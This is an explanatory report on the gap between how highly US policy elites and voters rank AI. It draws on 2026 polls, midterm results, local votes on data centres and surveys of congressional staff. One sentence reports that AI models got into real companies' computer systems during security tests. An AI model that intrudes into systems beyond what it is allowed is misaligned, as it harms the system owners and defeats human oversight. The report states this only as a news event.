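# The gap between elite and public attention to AI, and what it means for lasting AI law

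## What issue salience is, and how staff and voters can differ on it

Issue salience is the weight a person or group gives to one political issue relative to others. Political scientists first used the term to explain voting. Two people with the same opinions on every subject can still choose different candidates, because one cares most about taxes and the other about abortion. Salience also affects lawmaking, since legislators have time for only a few subjects and have reason to focus on those that voters will notice.

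In the United States, legislators' aides, officials and policy specialists appear to place artificial intelligence (AI) fairly high on the national agenda. Voters appear to place it much lower, although large majorities of them favour regulating it. Meanwhile, legislators in 48 states had introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026 by the summer of that year, according to *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, an article in Transformer, an online publication about AI.

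### Salience, position and intensity

A person's position on an issue is the policy she favours. Salience is how much the issue counts when she judges a politician. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, separates the two with the standard spatial model of voting, in which a voter prefers the candidate whose positions lie closest to her own. In its simplest form, the voter's dissatisfaction with a candidate is

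b₁|S₁ − Q₁| + b₂|S₂ − Q₂| + … + bₘ|Sₘ − Qₘ|

In this sum, S is the voter's position on each issue, Q is the candidate's position, and b is the issue's salience, meaning the weight the voter puts on it. The weights add up to 1, so an issue can gain weight only if others lose it.

A voter can support a law requiring developers to test powerful AI models before release, yet rank AI twentieth among 25 national issues and vote on prices. Suppose she stands at 9 on a 0-to-10 scale of support for AI testing, and gives AI a weight of 0.01 and prices a weight of 0.40. Candidate A agrees with her exactly on AI but stands 3 points away from her on prices. Candidate B opposes testing rules, at 1 on the scale, but stands only 1 point away from her on prices. The candidates tie on everything else. If her dissatisfaction with a candidate is the distance between them on each issue multiplied by that issue's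 weight, then added up, it is 0.40 × 3 = 1.20 for A and 0.01 × 8 + 0.40 × 1 = 0.48 for B. She therefore votes for B, who opposes a law she wants. With her opinion of AI testing and her weight on prices unchanged, she would switch to A only if her weight on AI rose above 0.10, ten times its present level.

Intensity is the strength of feeling behind a position. A voter may sincerely tell a pollster that she "strongly" supports AI testing, yet rank AI twentieth among her concerns because she rarely thinks about it at election time. She may rank prices first but have only a mild preference among the proposed remedies. In practice, people often feel strongly about the issues they rank highly. In a 2024 article for the political science website Good Authority, Alexander Kustov and James Dennison describe "issue publics", groups of citizens who care intensely about one topic, vote on it, give money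 and write letters. They cite gun control and legal immigration reform in the United States, where small, motivated groups of opponents have held off measures that majorities support.

Pollsters most often measure salience by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country. Wlezien objects that the answers mix how important an issue is with how much of a problem it is. An issue is important to a person if it carries weight with her, and it is a problem if policy or conditions fall short of what she wants. She will name the issue for which weight multiplied by shortfall is greatest. If inflation fell to a level that satisfied the voter in the example, she would stop naming prices even though they still had a weight of 0.40, and AI would move up a place without her thinking any more about it. Wlezien found this pattern in Gallup's polls from 1973 to 2000. More people named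 the economy when it weakened, and more people named foreign affairs when dislike of Russia was higher.

Rewording the poll question helps only partly. In *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, Jennings and Wlezien (2011) compared answers about the most important "problem" with answers about the most important "issue" and found them strikingly similar. In *Measuring Americans’ Issue Priorities*, however, Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) found more concern about global warming and the environment when they used a new version of the question. A low rank in a poll is therefore evidence of low salience, but the rank also depends on the question's wording and on the country's other problems at the time.

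People can keep their position on an issue after it becomes less salient, as happened with the environment. A review in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, examined a decade of polling and concluded that support for environmental protection had held up even though pollution had largely disappeared from the problems people named.

### The salience gap

The salience gap on an issue is the difference between its rank among policy elites and its rank among voters. Policy elites are the legislators, legislative staff, officials, lobbyists and specialists who help make policy. If staff rank AI fourth of 25 issues and voters rank it twentieth, the gap is 16 places.

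A figure like this applies only to the groups surveyed, the list of issues they were given and the date. Staff on a technology committee will probably rank AI higher than staff in an average office, and voters may answer differently from adults in general. A list that splits the cost of living into food, rent and fuel can push AI down two places even if no one's opinion has changed. A poll of voters taken in the autumn of an election is hard to compare with a survey of staff taken in a spring when their committee was considering an AI bill. Ranks also don't show how far apart issues are, and the twentieth issue may be only a percentage point or two behind the tenth.

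A salience gap is easy to confuse with a gap in positions, which exists when elites and voters want different policies. On AI, the salience gap could be large and the position gap small if both groups favour testing rules but only one thinks about the subject.

A knowledge gap exists when one group doesn't know something the other knows, including what the other group wants. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, surveyed 101 senior congressional aides in August 2016 and asked them to estimate support for five policies among their own constituents. Of these aides, 91% underestimated support for background checks on gun sales and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. Fewer than one in ten of the aides they approached took part, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Congress had recently voted on both subjects,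 so it is very unlikely that the aides were wrong because they had never had to think about these issues.

A gap in trust is another kind of difference. A voter may want AI testing, know that a bill would require it, and still expect the agency in charge to enforce the requirement badly.

High and low salience among elites and among voters combine into four situations, each with an example here:

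| | High salience among voters | Low salience among voters |
|---|---|---|
| **High salience among elites** | Covid-19 in 2020 | Capital requirements for banks in a year without a banking crisis |
| **Low salience among elites** | A rise in grocery prices that officials expect to pass quickly | Standard sizes for shipping pallets |

Issues move between cells. Covid-19 was voters' top concern in 2020, but economic worries overtook it after 2021 as the emergency faded. AI now seems to belong in the top-right cell, with bank capital requirements. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, describes technology policy in general as a field that experts have traditionally dominated and that is not highly salient to the public.

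### What legislative staff do

Legislative staff work for legislators and committees. They draft laws, which means turning an aim into text that specifies which companies a rule covers, what they must report, which agency enforces it and what happens if they refuse. They negotiate changes to that text with other offices, agencies and lobbyists, often before the legislators discuss it. They also advise legislators on what a bill would do, who supports it and how to vote.

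In the US Congress, the last of these jobs falls mainly to an office's chief of staff and legislative director, which is why Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues surveyed them. A House member may have up to 18 permanent full-time staff, who log calls, letters and emails by issue in a database and count the messages for and against a bill when they recommend a vote. The office sets its priorities at weekly meetings with the legislator, where staff review which issues constituents have raised most. If few constituents write about an issue, that review does not raise its priority, which then depends on the legislator, the staff and whichever outside groups have been in touch.

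Congressional staff also have limited time, so an aide who spends a month on an AI bill has a month less for other issues. In *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*, testimony to a House subcommittee in December 2025, Noveck put the number of messages Americans send to Congress at more than 81 million a year and noted that committees have roughly 40% fewer staff than in 1980.

Scholars disagree about how far staff follow their own priorities. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues cite earlier studies of Congress for the view that aides mirror their legislators because their careers depend on loyalty. But Michael Malbin, who did extensive fieldwork in Congress in the 1970s, found that many aides shaped legislation on their own initiative. Jacob Montgomery and Brendan Nyhan reported in 2016 that legislators who had exchanged a larger number of senior staff behaved more alike than their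 other characteristics would predict, which is hard to explain if aides only carry out instructions.

An aide has the most room to act independently when the legislator has no fixed view. Aides usually know the legislator's position on abortion before they read a bill, but they may get very little instruction on AI. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains congressional staff in AI policy, told Transformer that people in Congress come to him because their boss wants to do something on AI, and add, "That's all the direction I've gotten." Such an aide has to choose the problem as well as the remedy. The aide could reasonably pick chatbots that children use, job losses or the dangers of the most capable models, and for a while the legislator's priorities on AI will be the ones the aide chose.

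### How issues reach the agenda

The best-known account of how subjects get onto a legislature's agenda is in the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, call it a theory of policymaking under ambiguity, meaning that there is more than one way to think about the same problem. Kingdon described three streams that run separately most of the time. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should deal with, perhaps because of an accident or complaints about an existing programme. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals and test whether they are workable. The political stream consists of elections, changes of personnel, pressure from interest groups and shifts in the public mood. Now and then a crisis or a new government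 opens a "policy window". A policy entrepreneur, Kingdon's term for someone who puts time and resources into changing the agenda, can then attach a ready proposal to a problem that politicians want to solve.

Voters' attention is only one factor in this account, and a policy window can open without much of it. An open window also does not guarantee a law. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews later work that adds a second window for the decision itself, in which vetoes and party numbers matter. It also reports Thomas Birkland's finding that whether a disaster opens a window depends largely on whether the public was already interested, the cause is clear and organised groups are ready to use the event.

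There is some evidence that the public can influence the political agenda on AI. Schiff compared about 4.9 million public Twitter messages on AI from 2017 to 2019 with 1,477 from members of Congress. A rise in public attention to AI predicted a later rise in congressional attention. This held for discussion of AI in general and of its economic side, but not of its ethics. However, people who post about AI are not typical voters, and the data end three years before the release of ChatGPT, so the study is weak evidence about what ordinary voters can do now.

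Kingdon explains how issues gain attention, but the economist Anthony Downs was more concerned with how they lose it. *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) argues that public attention to most major domestic problems passes through five stages. In the first, the pre-problem stage, experts or interest groups may be alarmed but the public is not. In the second, a dramatic event makes the public aware of the problem and alarmed by it, and people are enthusiastic about solving it quickly. In the third, people gradually realise what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. In the fourth, interest declines as some people grow discouraged or bored and a newer issue takes over. In the fifth, the post-problem stage, the issue gets only occasional attention, but the agencies and programmes that governments created at the height of concern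 "almost always persist".

Downs offered that last claim as an observation. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran much of the War on Poverty of the 1960s and still existed when he wrote, but Congress replaced it with another agency in 1975 and closed the successor in 1981. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested the idea more widely by coding 2,071 events in which the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation between 1933 and 1982. Activity in most policy areas had a clear peak, usually during or just after the peak of public concern, and then fell, though not to its earlier level. In five areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, such as defence and welfare, activity after the peak decade was on average 66% higher than before it. Government stayed involved in the subject, but individual agencies were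 more typically replaced than left alone. In commerce, for instance, replacements rose from 38% of events in the 1930s to 76% in the 1940s.

Downs was describing programmes that governments set up once the public was alarmed, and the peaks that Peters and Hogwood found mostly came at such times. Much AI law seems to be arriving earlier, in something like the pre-problem stage. It does not have a surge of public enthusiasm behind it, and most voters have not yet had reason to consider its costs. Does a law stay effective if it was made when elites cared about the issue and voters did not?

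## How highly voters rank AI

In 2026 polls, the share of Americans who treated AI or its data centres as a political priority ranged from 1% to 57%. Data centres are the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run AI models, and by the autumn candidates of both parties were campaigning against them. The results vary partly because pollsters asked about different things, and a person can object to a data centre near her home without thinking about AI.

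Most of the variation in how highly voters rank AI comes from how pollsters ask the question. They can ask people to name a problem in their own words, pick one issue from a list, or rate every issue on the list separately. AI does better when people rate each issue separately than when they have to choose one.

### Naming the country's biggest problem

Each month Gallup (2026) asks adults an open question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People can give more than one answer, and Gallup sorts the answers into categories. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table shows that in September 2026, 1% of adults named the "advancement of computers/technology", while 30% named the government or poor leadership and 13% named inflation or the high cost of living.

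The table has no row for AI, and the closest category is technology. Some complaints about AI might be counted elsewhere, such as job losses under unemployment or a data centre's effect on power bills under the cost of living. Including these answers probably wouldn't raise AI's share much. In the same month, technology and unemployment each stood at 1%, energy was below half a percent, and the leftover category of other non-economic problems was at 5%. Even if every one of those answers had been about AI, the total would have been only about 7%. It could be much higher only if many people who named inflation or the government were thinking of AI.

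Gallup (2026) interviewed only 1,001 adults by telephone for its June poll, so 1% is ten people. With a margin of error of 4 percentage points, the poll can't reliably rank AI against subjects with similar percentages. Taxes, crime, abortion, national security and the environment also stood at 1% in September, and guns were below half a percent, yet hardly anyone would call abortion or guns unimportant in American elections. A small group that votes on one subject can have a lot of influence, as Kustov and Dennison found with gun control, and the open question isn't designed to detect such a group.

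The answers also depend on how badly things are going. In Wlezien's account, people name the issue for which weight multiplied by shortfall is greatest. Gallup's record on the economy suggests how large this effect can be. The share of adults naming an economic problem fell from 86% in February 2009, during the financial crisis, to 10% in January 2020, then rose to 46% in October 2022, when inflation was high. The drop between 2009 and 2020 is more likely to mean that fewer Americans had something to complain about than that they cared only an eighth as much about the economy.

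By the same arithmetic, a voter may not name AI as the biggest problem even when it decides her vote. The voter in the earlier example wanted strict testing of AI models and would have switched to candidate A once her weight on AI passed 0.10. Suppose that weight is now 0.12, while her weight on prices is still 0.40. Suppose also that current AI policy is 8 points away from what she wants and prices are 3 points away. Multiplying weight by shortfall gives 0.12 × 8 = 0.96 for AI and 0.40 × 3 = 1.20 for prices. She therefore tells Gallup that prices are the biggest problem, but votes for candidate A because of AI.

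People also have less reason to name a danger that has not yet hurt them. The 1% is best read as a minimum, since it leaves out voters who rank AI third or fourth, but it is not evidence that there are many such voters.

### Picking from a list and rating each issue

Giving voters a list of issues makes them only slightly more likely to choose AI when they can pick just one, even though a list reminds people of issues they would not have thought of. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports an NBC News poll from October in which 3% of voters called AI data centres the most important issue facing the country. Early in the year Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues, although it was rising the fastest.

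The shares are about ten times higher when people rate issues one at a time. In a poll taken from 8 to 12 October by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 35% counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, and 85% counted the economy. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) accordingly put living costs and health care well ahead of AI. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports a similar figure for the economy, which 84% of registered voters told the Pew Research Center was very important to their vote.

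Gallup used this format too. In *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, Saad (2026) reports that the economy, health care and the war with Iran led voters' priorities in late October, while 30% of registered voters rated the construction of data centres extremely important. In September, 1% of all adults had named technology in response to Gallup's open question. The two questions covered different groups and topics, but those differences are too small to explain the gap between 1% and 30%.

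Ratings run high because respondents can call every issue important, whereas the weights in Wlezien's model have a fixed total. The answer options can also encourage high ratings. When Gallup asked about the 2018 midterms, the choices were extremely, very, moderately and "not that important", so three of the four were for at least moderate importance.

The order of issues in a rating poll is therefore a better measure of salience than the percentages. By that measure, rating polls agree fairly well with polls that make people choose between issues. AI trails the economy by 50 points in the Associated Press and NORC poll, and it trails badly in every poll that makes people choose.

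### What drove votes in November 2026

Two polls on the midterm elections of 3 November seemed to contradict each other. A week after the vote, Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told a Newsweek webinar that in his firm's post-election survey "AI was literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). In NBC News's exit poll, however, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

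*Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026), an analysis of polls and local results, breaks the NBC figure into 23% who said "crucial" and 33% who said "major". The AP Voter Poll, a separate survey, found that about one in four voters called AI data centres crucial. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also describes data centres as a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. This only weakly confirms the NBC figure, because the two networks have shared an exit poll in past elections and both reported that 76% of voters opposed a data centre in their community.

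Buchanan's phrase "the bottom option" suggests that Cygnal's respondents chose from a list of things that might have driven their vote, whereas NBC's voters judged each issue separately. In the NBC poll, 90% called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran and 73% immigration enforcement. AI came last of the five at 56%. These shares add up to 382%, so the average voter rated nearly four of the five issues as crucial or major. A voter could easily have called AI a major factor in the NBC poll and then chosen the cost of living in Cygnal's.

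The best evidence that wording can produce such a gap is a national survey of 1,952 registered voters by the polling firm TrueDot, dated 29 October, which Lundry describes. TrueDot randomly split its sample in half. It asked one half directly how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote. It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and put the follow-up question only to people who said yes. In the first half, 57% reported an influence, compared with 33% in the second. With nearly a thousand people in each half, chance can't plausibly explain a 24-point difference.

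TrueDot's other questions produced lower figures still:

| What TrueDot measured | Share of registered voters |
|---|---|
| Candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote "a lot" or "some", asked directly | 57% |
| Those positions influenced their vote, asked after a yes-or-no question | 33% |
| The facilities themselves affected their vote | 23% |
| Data centres should be a priority for Washington in 2027 | 10% |
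| Data centres were the most important issue in their vote | 3% |

At 3%, data centres ranked 14th of 15 issues. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, paid for the survey and would benefit if voters didn't mind data centres. A sponsor could influence which questions a pollster asks and which results it publishes. But OpenAI would have had trouble producing the difference between two randomly chosen halves of the respondents, and the direct question gave almost the same result as NBC's.

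Lundry thinks many people will say an issue mattered to their vote if a pollster asks how much it mattered, and that many of them will say it didn't if given that option. That seems right, although a yes-or-no question may also miss people on whom the issue had a slight effect. Neither version of the question shows that anyone changed sides, since a loyal Democrat who opposes data centres can truthfully call them a major factor in a vote she would have cast anyway.

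Cygnal's 1% may also understate how much weight voters give AI. If both candidates in a race oppose new data centres, the issue can't affect a voter's choice, however much she cares about it. Something like this happened in several states. Andrew Mamo, a communications adviser who worked on campaigns in Texas and Michigan, told the Newsweek webinar that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas (who lost), and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania (who won), had both grown more sceptical of data centres as the election approached.

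The election results are hard to interpret. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres ended long Republican control of the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown ran advertisements calling his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio" and won by about five points. CBS News (2026) found that people who opposed a data centre in their community voted for Brown. But large majorities opposed one in every Senate battleground, so a candidate almost had to do well among them to win. Brown also had a large lead among voters who rated the economy badly.

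MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) cites an analysis by the broadcaster NPR that put spending on campaign advertisements mentioning data centres at more than $45 million since January. It is unclear whether the advertisements worked. Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't, and that operatives in both parties had told the New York Post before the vote that the message was performing poorly. Reason's explanation is that Republicans had also turned against data centres, so the issue did little to set Democrats apart. Campaigns may also have used the message most in races that were already difficult, and a simple comparison of results can't separate the two explanations.

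Reason nevertheless concludes that this was a data centre election, partly because voters' main complaint about data centres is that they raise electricity prices, which makes them a cost-of-living issue. Lundry concludes from the same complaint that the election was about affordability, and that data centres were the most visible part of it. His reading fits the rankings better. A voter who minds a data centre because of her power bill would probably mind it less if the bill fell, and would have no particular reason to care what the computers inside were doing.

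### What voters want, and how much they have heard

Voters' positions on AI are far more one-sided than their priorities. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 91% called guardrails on AI important. Such wide agreement is easier to get on a general proposal. "Guardrails" can mean anything from parental controls on a chatbot to a licence for the most powerful models, and the word doesn't bring any drawbacks to mind. A specific bill would probably get less support.

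Surveys after the election had similar results. Navigator Research's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026) covers 3,000 midterm voters, who preferred the progressive position on AI to the conservative one by a double-digit margin. Navigator is a progressive polling project, and the size of such a lead depends on how the pollster words each position. Cygnal, which works for Republicans, asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, and respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Yet only 1% of the same respondents said that AI had driven their vote.

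Majorities in both parties oppose having a data centre in their community, including 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans in the CBS exit poll. Opposition is higher when the data centres are closer to home. When Stockton University asked New Jersey voters about data centres in the country as a whole, they split 40% to 40%, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. Local opposition is therefore a poor guide to what people think of AI as a national issue.

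Voters rank AI low even though many have heard a lot about it. Narrative Strategies (2026) asked 1,033 registered voters between 19 and 22 June how much they had recently seen, read or heard about five subjects. AI came first, with 48% saying "a lot", ahead of social media at 40%, health care costs at 36% and data centres at 33%. Yet health care was near the top of voters' priorities in October and AI was not. News coverage can make people familiar with an issue without making it matter to their vote, so counting headlines or social media posts is likely to overstate AI's importance to voters.

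### The local ballot measures

In the 3 November elections, voters in ten states decided local ballot measures on data centres. Mills, using a count by the election reference site Ballotpedia, reports that 40 of 41 measures went against development. Voters approved 27 that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have allowed or helped construction. Lundry, who built a tracker of the measures, counts 46 of 47 against development. The tracker is hosted on Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which used Ballotpedia's list, county election offices and local news reports. In both counts, the only exception was in Harwood, North Dakota.

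Most of the votes were decided by wide margins. The side that wanted to restrict data centres won 73% of the roughly 260,000 votes across Lundry's 47 measures. Ohio had 21 of the measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five towns there that approved outright bans, including Piqua and Urbana. Other towns, such as Conneaut and Defiance, banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts.

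The margin shrank when the question was less direct. The restricting side averaged 81% in advisory votes on whether residents wanted data centres at all, and 79% in votes on a specific project. It averaged 51% in five measures that only changed procedures and never mentioned data centres, such as a requirement for a public vote on large developments. One of these, Harwood's measure, would have required an independent review and a public hearing before the approval of large industrial projects, and about 75% of 430 voters rejected it. People may be much more willing to vote against a building than for a process, and most AI safety legislation consists of processes, such as testing and reporting.

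Voters decide a ballot measure on its own, so these landslides don't prove that AI is highly salient. They don't have to weigh data centres against prices or immigration, so in Wlezien's model data centres have a weight of 1 on that line of the ballot. The result shows which side voters are on but not how much they would give up for it when choosing a senator, so a landslide is compatible with Cygnal's 1%.

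The effort people make to get a measure onto the ballot is better evidence of salience. In February the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, approved four rezonings that opened about 546 acres of farmland and other rural land to data centres. Residents collected enough signatures to put all four to a vote. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but about 80% of voters chose to overturn the rezonings anyway. The issue clearly mattered a great deal to the people who carried the petitions.

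There are not many such places. Their 260,000 votes compare with more than 100 million in the 2022 national midterms, and some people voted on several measures. The places were also not typical, since a measure usually reaches the ballot where a developer has proposed a project or residents fear that one will. Opposition extends beyond these places. In a Bowling Green State University poll in October, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. But the poll again measured people's positions, and few of those in favour will have gone out with a petition.

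The measures record a real grievance, and AI is one part of it. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls data centres "a convenient proxy" for wider debates about the future, including inequality and the power of technology billionaires. The voters Mamo heard from were angry less about any specific thing AI was doing than about a world moving out of their control. In TrueDot's survey, people's main worry about data centres was the electricity bill, ahead of harms from AI itself.

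### Whether AI's salience rose during 2026

Between late July and September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that AI models had got into real companies' computer systems during security tests. These disclosures were plausibly among the year's events most likely to make voters think about the dangers of advanced AI. Gallup's open question is the most useful way to check whether they did, because Gallup asked it every month in the same form.

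The technology row hardly moved. It was below half a percent from January to March, 1% in April, below half a percent again from May to July, and 1% in August and September. The last two readings came after the first disclosures, but the rounded figure had already reached 1% in April, and a few respondents are enough to move it. The argument over data centres was also growing in those months, so even a clear rise would have had at least two possible causes. If the incidents changed voters' priorities, the change was too small for a poll of about a thousand people to detect.

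The evidence of an increase is better over a longer period. Blue Rose found that AI was the fastest-rising issue early in the year. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports another Associated Press and NORC poll, in which Americans had become more concerned about AI's environmental effects over the previous year. Reason argues that even 3% naming data centres as the top issue is a big change from 2024, when practically no one would have done so. That is fair, but an issue that starts near zero can rise faster than any other and still rank near the bottom.

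### The range that the polls support

Polls that ask similar questions get similar results. When people have to choose a single issue or name one unprompted, between 1% and 3% put AI or data centres first. When pollsters ask for a strong commitment, or give people an easy way to say no, the share is between about a quarter and a third. NBC's 23% and the AP Voter Poll's one in four chose "crucial", Gallup's 30% chose "extremely important", and TrueDot's 33% comes after its yes-or-no question. The 35% who counted AI among their most important issues in the October poll by the Associated Press and NORC is only slightly higher. The share exceeds half only when pollsters ask directly about influence and count the milder answers as well.

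A reasonable estimate is that AI, including its data centres, is the top concern of 1% to 3% of American voters and a serious concern for roughly a quarter to a third. Blue Rose, TrueDot and Cygnal all ranked AI outside the top half of their issue lists. Blue Rose ranked it 29th of 39, equivalent to about 19th of 25. TrueDot ranked it 14th of 15, equivalent to about 23rd of 25, and Cygnal ranked it last. These conversions are rough because each pollster divides up the issues differently. The estimated shares of voters cover every reason for caring about AI, from power bills to jobs, so the share who give serious weight to rules for the most capable models is probably smaller.

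## How highly legislative staff rank AI, and whether they mean the same problems

No published survey appears to have asked legislative staff and voters to rank the same list of issues, so nobody can yet quantify the salience gap for AI. Existing surveys of staff measure three different things: what aides themselves think about AI, what they say their member of Congress thinks, and what they believe voters think. The results differ so much that anyone who confuses them will misjudge the gap.

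### What staff themselves think

The best evidence that staff rank AI highly comes from Penta Group, a consultancy that advises companies on policy. Its *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026) reports a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, taken between 3 February and 20 April. Respondents picked the three areas, out of 18, that most needed additional federal regulation. AI came first, chosen by 51%, ahead of cryptocurrencies at 34% and health care costs at 27%.

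Voters answered very differently at about the same time. AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in Blue Rose Research's (2026) late-January poll of 8,559 people. Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026) reports that in May, 1% of 1,500 likely voters in closely contested congressional districts chose AI as the issue Congress should make its top priority.

Much of the gap between AI's rank among staff (first of 18) and among voters (29th of 39) probably comes from Penta's question. Penta's list leaves out inflation, immigration, taxes and the war with Iran, so AI did not have to compete with most of the subjects that voters put first. The question also favours new industries because it asks about the need for additional regulation, which is greatest where there is little regulation now. That would explain why cryptocurrencies came second, although few people in Washington would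 call them the country's second most important issue. An aide can believe that AI is the least regulated industry in America and still work mostly on other issues, such as the budget.

Voters might also have put AI near the top if Penta had asked them. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quotes a Reuters/Ipsos poll from October in which most voters wanted the government to write new AI regulations. Most also thought that Congress and the Trump administration were not taking the risks seriously enough. That seems at odds with the idea that voters pay less attention to AI, although a voter can hold that view without giving AI much weight.

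Penta's sample is large, but it covers Congress, the administration, federal agencies and "key opinion formers", and the published results do not separate congressional aides from the rest.

CNCT Capitol Pulse surveys only congressional aides, but its AI questions have covered their positions rather than how highly they rank the issue. HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs*, an article on a website for congressional staff, reported that 57% of aides favoured a combination of federal and state rules and 37% wanted federal rules only. Republican and Democratic aides gave almost identical answers. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reported the same result on 3 February.

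Another Capitol Pulse question asked aides whether the federal government or private industry should regulate AI. HillFaith's *Congressional Aides Nearly Unanimous Feds Should Regulate AI* reports that 86% chose the government, but this is the unweighted average of 77% among Republicans and 96% among Democrats. The figures for aides over 30 and under 30 were both higher, at 88% and 94%, so Democrats probably made up more than half of the sample. HillFaith gives no sample size for either question. Still, the answers suggest that most aides want AI regulated, as most voters do, and that the two groups' positions differ little.

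How aides spend their time is better evidence of their priorities than their answers to these questions. Mintz's *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, describes a bipartisan draft of a general federal AI law and ten AI bills that the House Science Committee advanced in a single session. Staff had to write and negotiate all of these in the months when 1% of battleground voters wanted AI to be Congress's top priority. Staff therefore probably do give AI more weight than voters do, although one would expect a science committee to have the most AI bills. How much more weight they give it is unknown.

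### What staff say about their member and about voters

In 2023 Punchbowl News, which covers Congress, and the public affairs firm LSG surveyed senior congressional staff for an edition of *The Canvass Capitol Hill*. 63% said their member thought it important for Congress to prioritise legislation on the risks of AI. The figure was 71% in Democratic offices and 55% in Republican ones. Only 13% of all respondents expected Congress to pass AI regulation that year, the same share that expected a law on banking for the marijuana industry.

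These two results are compatible. Staff rated AI on its own rather than against other issues, and questions like that produce high ratings among aides just as they do among voters. Whether staff expect a bill to pass depends on deadlines and agreement between the parties as well as on priority. The bill that the most staff expected to pass, at 82%, renewed the powers of the Federal Aviation Administration, which Congress has to do every few years.

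Staff and lobbyists have remained doubtful about most AI laws. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025) covers 85 senior aides, and Punchbowl News' *The Canvass K Street March 2026* (2026) covers 187 senior lobbyists and officials of companies, trade associations and non-profits. (K Street is the Washington street traditionally associated with lobbying firms.) Both groups estimated what Congress would pass in 2026:

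| Subject of the law | Group | Share expecting it to pass in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of children online | Lobbyists, March 2026 | 45% |
| Protection of children online | Staff, November 2025 | 40% |
| Export controls on AI chips | Lobbyists, March 2026 | 29% |
| Preemption of state AI rules | Staff, November 2025 | 25% |
| Limits on semiconductor exports | Staff, November 2025 | 23% |
| AI standards | Lobbyists, March 2026 | 10% |

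Staff who were asked about voters put AI much lower. In the April 2026 edition of *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, 6% of senior staff included AI and data centres among the three issues that would matter most to Americans in the midterm elections, while 93% included the cost of living. Lobbyists had given nearly the same answer in March, at 4%. Half of the same lobbyists said concerns about the misuse of generative AI would be important to voters, but that question asked them to rate the issue rather than pick three, and most of that half chose the milder answer, "somewhat important".

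The Canvass surveys are small and their respondents volunteer. Punchbowl News (2025) invites senior congressional staff to sign up for the pool, and LSG surveys them online (Punchbowl News, *The Canvass End of Year Report*, 2025). About a quarter of the November respondents were communications directors or press secretaries, who may follow the news more closely than bills. The published April slide gives no sample size and contains an error: it shows 9% of all staff naming crime, but only 2% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans. If the April sample was about as large as November's, the 6% who named AI were five people.

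### How senior staff misjudge their constituents

Staff may misjudge what voters think. In a 2016 survey by Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues, senior aides estimated the percentage of people in their member's district or state who would agree with each of five policies. Most were wrong about background checks on gun sales and limits on carbon dioxide. The other three policies were repeal of the Affordable Care Act (the 2010 health insurance law), more spending on infrastructure and a higher minimum wage.

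The researchers then compared each guess with an estimate of actual opinion in that district or state. For four of the policies, they applied a statistical model to a national survey of about 50,000 people, because no district had enough respondents to measure its opinion directly. The model estimates how opinion varies with people's characteristics and location, then weights those estimates by the make-up of each district's population. They took their estimates for carbon dioxide from an earlier study that used a similar method.

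Aides' guesses of constituent support ranged from 0% to 100%, while actual support varied much less. Support for background checks, for example, was between 73% and 95% in every district. On carbon dioxide, 72% of the aides who answered were off by more than seven percentage points, which is roughly the uncertainty in the district estimates. Aides mostly overestimated how conservative their constituents were. On the Affordable Care Act, though, every Democratic aide underestimated support for repeal and nearly every Republican aide overestimated it.

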